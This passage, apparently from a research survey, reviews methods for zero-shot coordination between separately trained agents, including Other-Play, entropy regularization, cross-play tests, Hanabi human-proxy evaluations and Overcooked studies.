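In their simplest test, three levers have random rewards that each agent observes with an error, and choosing different levers incurs a penalty of 2. Suppose the true rewards are 6.5 and 6 for two levers and much lower for the third, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each agent ranks the two good levers wrongly about 36 percent of the time, so they disagree about which is better about 46 percent of the time. If each pulls the lever that looks better, they often incur the penalty even though both levers are good.

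Anwar and colleagues turn this back into an ordinary coordination problem by treating each agent's version of the task as a private observation within a larger game. Everyone knows which tasks are possible and how errors arise, so the larger game is common knowledge. The designer then trains agents on many tasks and many errors at once. These agents coordinated with separately trained partners much better than agents trained by self-play did.

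The benefit was greatest when the agents played repeatedly. In a 16-round version of the lever game, Anwar and colleagues paired an agent that saw the rewards exactly with one whose errors were larger than the typical differences between levers. If their training had covered partners with many levels of error, the pair did about as well as two agents that both saw the rewards exactly. They had no such advantage in a single round, because the badly informed agent could not learn from its partner's choices.

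Both designers have to adopt the wider training. When only one agent had it, the pair usually did little better than if neither had. The experiments used small artificial worlds, and coordination worsened as the number of agents grew, so Anwar and colleagues call their results preliminary.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Another practical drawback of Other-Play is that someone has to list the game's symmetries in advance. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. Learning algorithms often add a small bonus for randomness, or entropy, to keep agents trying different actions. Forkel and colleagues prove, for an idealized form of training, that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same joint strategy, and that this strategy treats interchangeable options alike. After training,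 the designer has each agent always take the action it learned to favor most.

They illustrate the problem with a game in which both players receive the payoff shown:

| Common payoff | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Row: 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Row: 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play leads both players to choose action 1 or both to choose action 2, for a payoff of 2. When agents from separate runs are paired, half the pairs match and get 2 and the other half mismatch and get −2, so the average is 0. Action 3 guarantees 1, whereas actions 1 and 2 each average 1/3 against a partner who acts at random. An agent therefore comes to favor action 3 if its training pushes every player towards randomness.

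In Hanabi, a standard learning algorithm with an unusually large bonus achieved nearly perfect cross-play between runs. Forkel and colleagues report that it outperformed all the earlier specialized methods. But the bonus can also make agents compatible by making them all play badly, as it did in Yokai, a newer test environment. The lever game shows how a large bonus can mislead agents. With a partner who pulls all ten levers at random, a lever with a reward of 1 has an expected value of 0.1, and the odd lever only 0.09. So when the bonus is large enough for the theorem to apply, agents favor the nine higher-reward levers and again match only one time in nine.

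Nearly all cross-play scores come from one team running its own code several times. Designers who each wrote the method from scratch might produce less compatible agents. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) simulated separate designers by varying the details of an Other-Play program for Yokai. They made 22 versions, trained each eight times and kept the 11 that did well enough in self-play. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

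This suggests that designers who agree on Other-Play need not agree on every detail of the code. However, the same team wrote all 22 versions and varied details it had chosen in advance. Independent designers might interpret a description of the method differently. Agents built on language models also face the coordination problem. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that different models adopt clashing conventions and that each treats its own as natural.

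### Human partners

Human partners also learn separately from the agent, and no designer can program them. Testing agents with people is slow and expensive, so Dizdarević and colleagues built substitutes for human Hanabi players. They trained these proxies to imitate people in more than 100,000 two-player games from a website, then improved them through self-play while penalizing departures from the human style. Each agent in the table played 1,000 games with the proxies. A game with three mistakes scored 0.

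| Agent paired with the human proxies | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a model of 1,858 human games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Human proxies with each other | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-belief learning did best although it used no human games. During training, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as though a player with a fixed, simple strategy had made them. The agent then takes a hint that a card is blue to mean only that, so the partners cannot develop a private code. Other-Play had a median of 19 but an average of only 13.91, which suggests that many games went well and a large minority ended in zero.

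Data about the partner can also solve the problem. An agent trained as a best response to a model of *all* the website's games averaged 22.59 with the proxies, almost as much as the proxies scored with each other. But the website's players follow a published set of conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues trained the proxies on the same games. The agent had in effect learned one community's conventions, and its score doesn't measure how well it would do with people who play differently.

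Other studies with real people have used Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs prepare soup together. One approach is to train an agent with many different partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) instead trains one agent in many different kitchens. In its human studies, this agent cooperated with people better than one trained with a population of partners. This may seem surprising, since strangers' conventions are supposed to be what makes them difficult to work with.

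*OvercookedV2* (2025) attributes most failures with new partners in the original game to situations the agent never encountered in training, rather than to clashing conventions. For example, an unfamiliar partner may leave an onion somewhere unexpected, and the agent hasn't learned how to respond. Training in many kitchens would help with this even if it taught the agent nothing about conventions. Success in Overcooked is therefore weak evidence that an agent could choose the right lever.

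High cross-play scores don't guarantee success with people either. Hu and colleagues' self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with partners from other runs of the same program, but people from the board game club scored only 9.15 with it. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether the agents that rank highest in cross-play also rank highest with people, and describes a planned study with 100 participants to find out.
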